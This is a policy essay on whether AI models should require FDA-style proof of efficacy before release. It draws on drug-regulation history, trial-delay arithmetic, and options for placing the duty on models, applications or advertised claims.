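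Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term approval regulation for a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. They argue that the tests and the veto reinforce each other. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely.

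Requiring proof of efficacy before release can give a company a reason to run a trial it would otherwise skip. Suppose a company thinks its AI tutor has a 70% chance of working, and a trial would cost $5 million. Schools can't tell whether the tutor works, so without a trial it will earn $100 million either way. If the company runs a trial and publishes it, a good result leaves sales at $100 million and a bad one cuts them to $20 million. The company can then expect $71 million after paying for the trial, so it makes more money by skipping the trial unless a good result would raise sales by more than about $41 million. If a regulator blocks tutors that are untested or fail their trials, the company earns nothing without a trial and can expect $65 million with one, so it runs the trial.

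Drug companies have another reason to behave well, because they earn more from their newest products than from old ones and will need the regulator's approval for the next one. The same should be true of AI developers, which replace their models even faster.

A regulator has much less leverage once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The makers owed the agency 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments and submitted another eight studies for review. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, which summarizes an expert discussion, describes approval before sale as potentially the most powerful point of intervention, because companies then have the most reason to comply.

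A veto also shifts work to the developer, who has to produce the evidence under approval regulation. When a government institute instead gets early access to a model, its own staff have to find the problems, as Connor Dunlop, who co-wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, points out in the interview *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023).

By the same calculation, a veto could deprive pupils of a tutor that probably works. If the tutor would earn only $6 million, taking it to trial would lose $0.8 million on average, and a small company would sensibly abandon it.

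### What the 1962 drug law cost

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of how requiring proof of efficacy affected the number of new drugs. Between 1951 and 1962, American companies introduced about 41 drugs with a new active ingredient a year. Between 1963 and 1970, after Congress began to require proof of efficacy, they introduced about 16 a year. Peltzman attributed the fall to the law.

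Peltzman looked at sales to find out what patients had gained in return. If doctors had been prescribing many useless new drugs before 1962, they should have learned from experience and stopped, so sales of those drugs should have fallen faster than sales of drugs approved under the new law. He found little sign of this. He concluded that the law had cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

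Critics point out that the number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, three years before the 1962 law, and that it also fell in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy in the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States anyway, the law and other factors specific to the United States together account for a further halving, which is still a large reduction.

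The 1962 law also gave the FDA more time to block unsafe drugs, extending the limit from 60 days to 180, according to *Certified Safe*. Some of the delay may therefore have come from closer safety checks rather than from the efficacy requirement. The drugs that never appeared may also not have been the valuable ones. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, argued in 1974 that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same, though he was defending his own agency.

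The weakest part of Peltzman's method is its use of sales to measure efficacy. Many patients recover without treatment, and a doctor who has prescribed a drug will naturally credit it for the recovery. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved before 1962, it judged nearly a third of them ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing some of them for over a decade. The law probably reduced the number of new drugs, but it is much less clear that it left patients worse off.

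Delays to good drugs have led to deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an Out of Control essay responding to Kevin Hassett's comparison of AI models with drugs, gives the example of beta blockers. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until well into the 1970s. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a bad drug but hardly ever for delaying a good one. AI regulators would have the same incentive to be cautious.

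(Encainide and flecainide, the heart drugs that turned out to kill patients, are an example on the other side.)

### A nine-month trial of a twelve-month product

The essay points out that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, while a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the figure for drugs starts with discovery in the laboratory and the figure for models covers only their useful life. But when a model's life is short, a delay before release uses up a larger share of it. The table shows how much of that life remains if the developer has to finish a trial before release and the model's successor arrives on schedule.

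| Life of the model | Left after a three-month trial | Left after a nine-month trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 7 months (70%) | 1 month (10%) |
| 12 months | 9 months (75%) | 3 months (25%) |
| 15 months | 12 months (80%) | 6 months (40%) |

If a product is used for twelve months before it is replaced, a nine-month trial takes up three-quarters of that time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many products would fail and how much harm those failures would do. Suppose nine AI tutors in ten help pupils, the tenth harms them, and a trial always identifies the harmful one. Delaying all ten by nine months is worthwhile only if the harmful tutor's monthly harm is nearly seven times the monthly benefit of a helpful one. If half of all tutors were harmful, the trials would be worthwhile as long as the harm was at least three-quarters of the benefit.

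If a useless tutor only wastes some money and time, a regulator has little reason to hold back good tutors by requiring proof of efficacy. The case for requiring that proof before release therefore depends on products that harm people when they fail, as the ordinary chatbot harmed the Turkish pupils who practised with it.

The three-quarters figure overstates the loss if every model has to pass a trial, because each model's successor would be delayed too. Each model would still be on sale for twelve months. Users would always be nine months behind, but they would have the previous model in the meantime. In Merali's experiment with office workers, a year of model progress cut the time people needed by 8%, so a nine-month lag would make such tasks take about 6% longer, which is a real loss but much smaller than three-quarters of the benefit.

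The lag would matter more where progress is faster or an opponent doesn't wait. A company would be defending its network with last year's model against criminals using this year's. A developer in a country with no such rule could sell its model immediately, while its American rival would lose most of the time it had to sell its own.

Developers have resisted delays much shorter than a nine-month trial. The draft order that President Trump refused to sign in May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. A nine-month trial would take nine times as long as the signed order allows, and would be compulsory. Provisional permission, which Germany gives to health apps,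 avoids most of the delay but lets companies sell some products that turn out not to work.

### Computers, search engines and the user's own judgement

Companies did not have to prove that computers or search engines were beneficial before releasing them. If the United States had required such proof in the 1980s, computers might well have failed the test. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. The economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the one that followed the introduction of electric motors, which did little for factories until owners rebuilt their plants around them about 40 years later.

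There is a strong argument against making the release of a whole general purpose model depend on proof of efficacy. A trial in the first year would measure what people gain from the model before they have learned how to use it, and it couldn't test the most valuable use if nobody had invented it yet.

The argument doesn't show that every use of a computer was beneficial, though. American schools had been buying educational software for decades when the Department of Education commissioned a large randomised trial of reading and maths programs, with 439 teachers in 132 schools. The results, published in 2007, showed no significant gain in test scores. Governments also require proof for some uses of computers. A pilot can't decide by trial and error whether the autopilot works, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies modern aircraft, which depend on software. *Certified Safe* takes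 its model from that certification process.

Opponents of a requirement can also argue that adults should decide for themselves what helps them. Economists call a product or service an experience good if buyers can judge its quality by using it, and a credence good if they can't judge its quality even afterwards. A recipe is an experience good because anyone can taste the dish, while legal advice is often a credence good.

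A compulsory trial would add little where users of a general purpose model can see whether an answer worked. They often can't when they ask about symptoms or legal disputes, or use the model to learn. Even doctors, who have years of training and see many patients, kept prescribing drugs that didn't work. A 13-year-old who has a chatbot finish their homework probably won't notice that it isn't teaching them any algebra.

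Out of Control also argues that approval regimes favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays. The largest developers could easily pay for trials. Trials of twenty uses might need about 36,000 people and, at a guessed $200 per person, would cost $7.2 million. Dunlop said in 2023 that a single large training run could cost hundreds of millions. A start-up testing an algebra tutor would need about 800 pupils and $160,000, which might be an engineer's salary for a year. Dunlop suggests copying the European Medicines Agency, which has an office to help small companies and may charge them lower fees.

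### Whether general purpose models meet the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that have made approval regulation workable for drugs, but take no position on whether such regulation is good. The judgments below about general purpose models draw on their analysis.

| Condition | Drugs | General purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule stays the same | Partly met: a frozen version is definite, but extra training or new tools can change what it does |
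| Identifiable firms | The FDA knows who is responsible for each drug | Met for the largest developers, but not for everyone who adapts a downloadable model |
| Measurable risks | Researchers know to look for harms such as liver damage and can count them | Met for some everyday mistakes, but not for catastrophes |
| Observable testing | The FDA knows about a trial before it starts | Not met: developers can test in private and publish what they like |
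| Observable development | It is hard to sell a new drug unnoticed | Partly met: large training runs need data centres that outsiders can detect, but small modifications don't |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and professional bodies help to enforce the rules | Mostly not met: anyone can open a chat assistant without going through a professional |

So the largest developers clearly meet only one of the six conditions, that the regulator can identify them. But Carpenter and Ezell stress that the missing conditions could develop. Drug regulation did not start with all six in place, and American law gave the government no veto over most drugs until 1938. The FDA can see drug trials partly because the law makes companies register a drug before testing it on people.

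AI developers could fairly easily meet the condition that testing be observable if a law required them to register trials in advance. Registration would matter a great deal for efficacy, because without it a developer could run twenty private trials of a useless model and publish only the one that succeeded by luck.

Carpenter and Ezell's greatest doubts are about enforcing the rules and measuring risk. Drug regulators count known harms in thousands of patients, whereas an AI regulator would have to judge the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. This is mainly a problem for proof of safety. To measure the benefit of an algebra tutor, a researcher can use common algebra tests and as large a sample as the budget allows. Proof of efficacy for a single stated use therefore fits the drug model better than proof that a powerful AI system will never cause a disaster.

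That advantage disappears if the developer has to prove that the whole model is beneficial, because nobody can list all its uses.

### Model, application or claim

A law could require proof of efficacy for the model, for a finished application or for a company's claims, and that choice determines what has to wait for a trial.

| Duty attaches to | What has to wait | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Every use of it, good or bad | No trial can cover uses that nobody has listed |
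| The application | One product, such as an algebra tutor | The general chat assistant, which has no single purpose |
| The claim | One statement, such as "helps pupils learn algebra" | Companies that make no claim |

The drawbacks of delay are worst if the duty to prove efficacy falls on the model rather than on each application. A programmer who wants help with code would have to wait while researchers tested the model on 13-year-olds. The AI Now Institute, which favours placing the duty on applications, says that developers of the underlying models would at least have to document them properly. Dunlop imagines a central body examining foundation models while existing regulators approve the applications in their own fields.

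Requiring evidence only for advertised claims causes the least delay. The developer can release the model on the first day and, if the trial succeeds, advertise its benefits for pupils nine months later. This may also be the safest option under American law. Out of Control argues that requiring approval for tools that produce speech looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Requiring evidence for advertising is much less open to that objection, since the FTC already does so.

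However, a company can avoid the duty by making no claims about benefits. A regulator could partly address this by naming some high-stakes uses, such as help with symptoms, legal disputes and schoolwork. A developer whose assistant handles many such requests would then have to supply evidence of benefit or tell users that it has no such evidence. Some people would ignore the notice, just as they ignore disclaimers now. But a company that had to show it to millions of pupils every day might decide to run a trial instead.

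### Models already on sale

A new requirement to prove efficacy would take effect when hundreds of millions of people already use these models. Congress faced the same problem in 1962 with drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone. Those drugs stayed on sale while the government checked whether they worked.

In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to check whether drugs were effective. The Academy set up 30 expert panels, each responsible for a class of drugs. The panels examined about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 products, using published studies, the makers' own evidence and their members' judgement. They rated each claim as, for example, effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. Makers generally had a year to find better evidence for claims rated probably effective and six months for those rated possibly effective.

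The panels found substantial evidence for only about 30% of the claims. Only 434 drugs, about one in nine, had substantial evidence for every claim their makers made. But most of the drugs stayed on the market with fewer uses. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, and was still considering another 167.

A review of AI models could copy much of this. Panels of teachers, lawyers and programmers could judge the claims companies already make, starting with existing evidence, and the models would stay available during the review. A company that failed to support a claim about schoolwork would have to drop it or add a warning, but people could still use the model for other purposes, such as finding recipes.

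Reviews of AI models would have to be much faster than the drug review, which was still unfinished after 18 years. Some drug makers fought it in court. Upjohn defended Panalba, an antibiotic combination, until 1970, although a panel had unanimously rejected it. Drugs stay the same for decades, so a late verdict on one was still useful. If a verdict on a chat assistant took even two years, it would usually concern a model that nobody was using any more.

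The FDA saved time by applying each verdict to other companies' drugs with the same active ingredient. AI panels could do something similar by judging a way of using models instead of a particular version. A finding that pupils learn less when a chatbot gives them the answers would probably still apply after the chatbot's model changed. A finding that hints do no harm would be less likely to hold, because a new model might give hints that leave the pupil nothing to work out.
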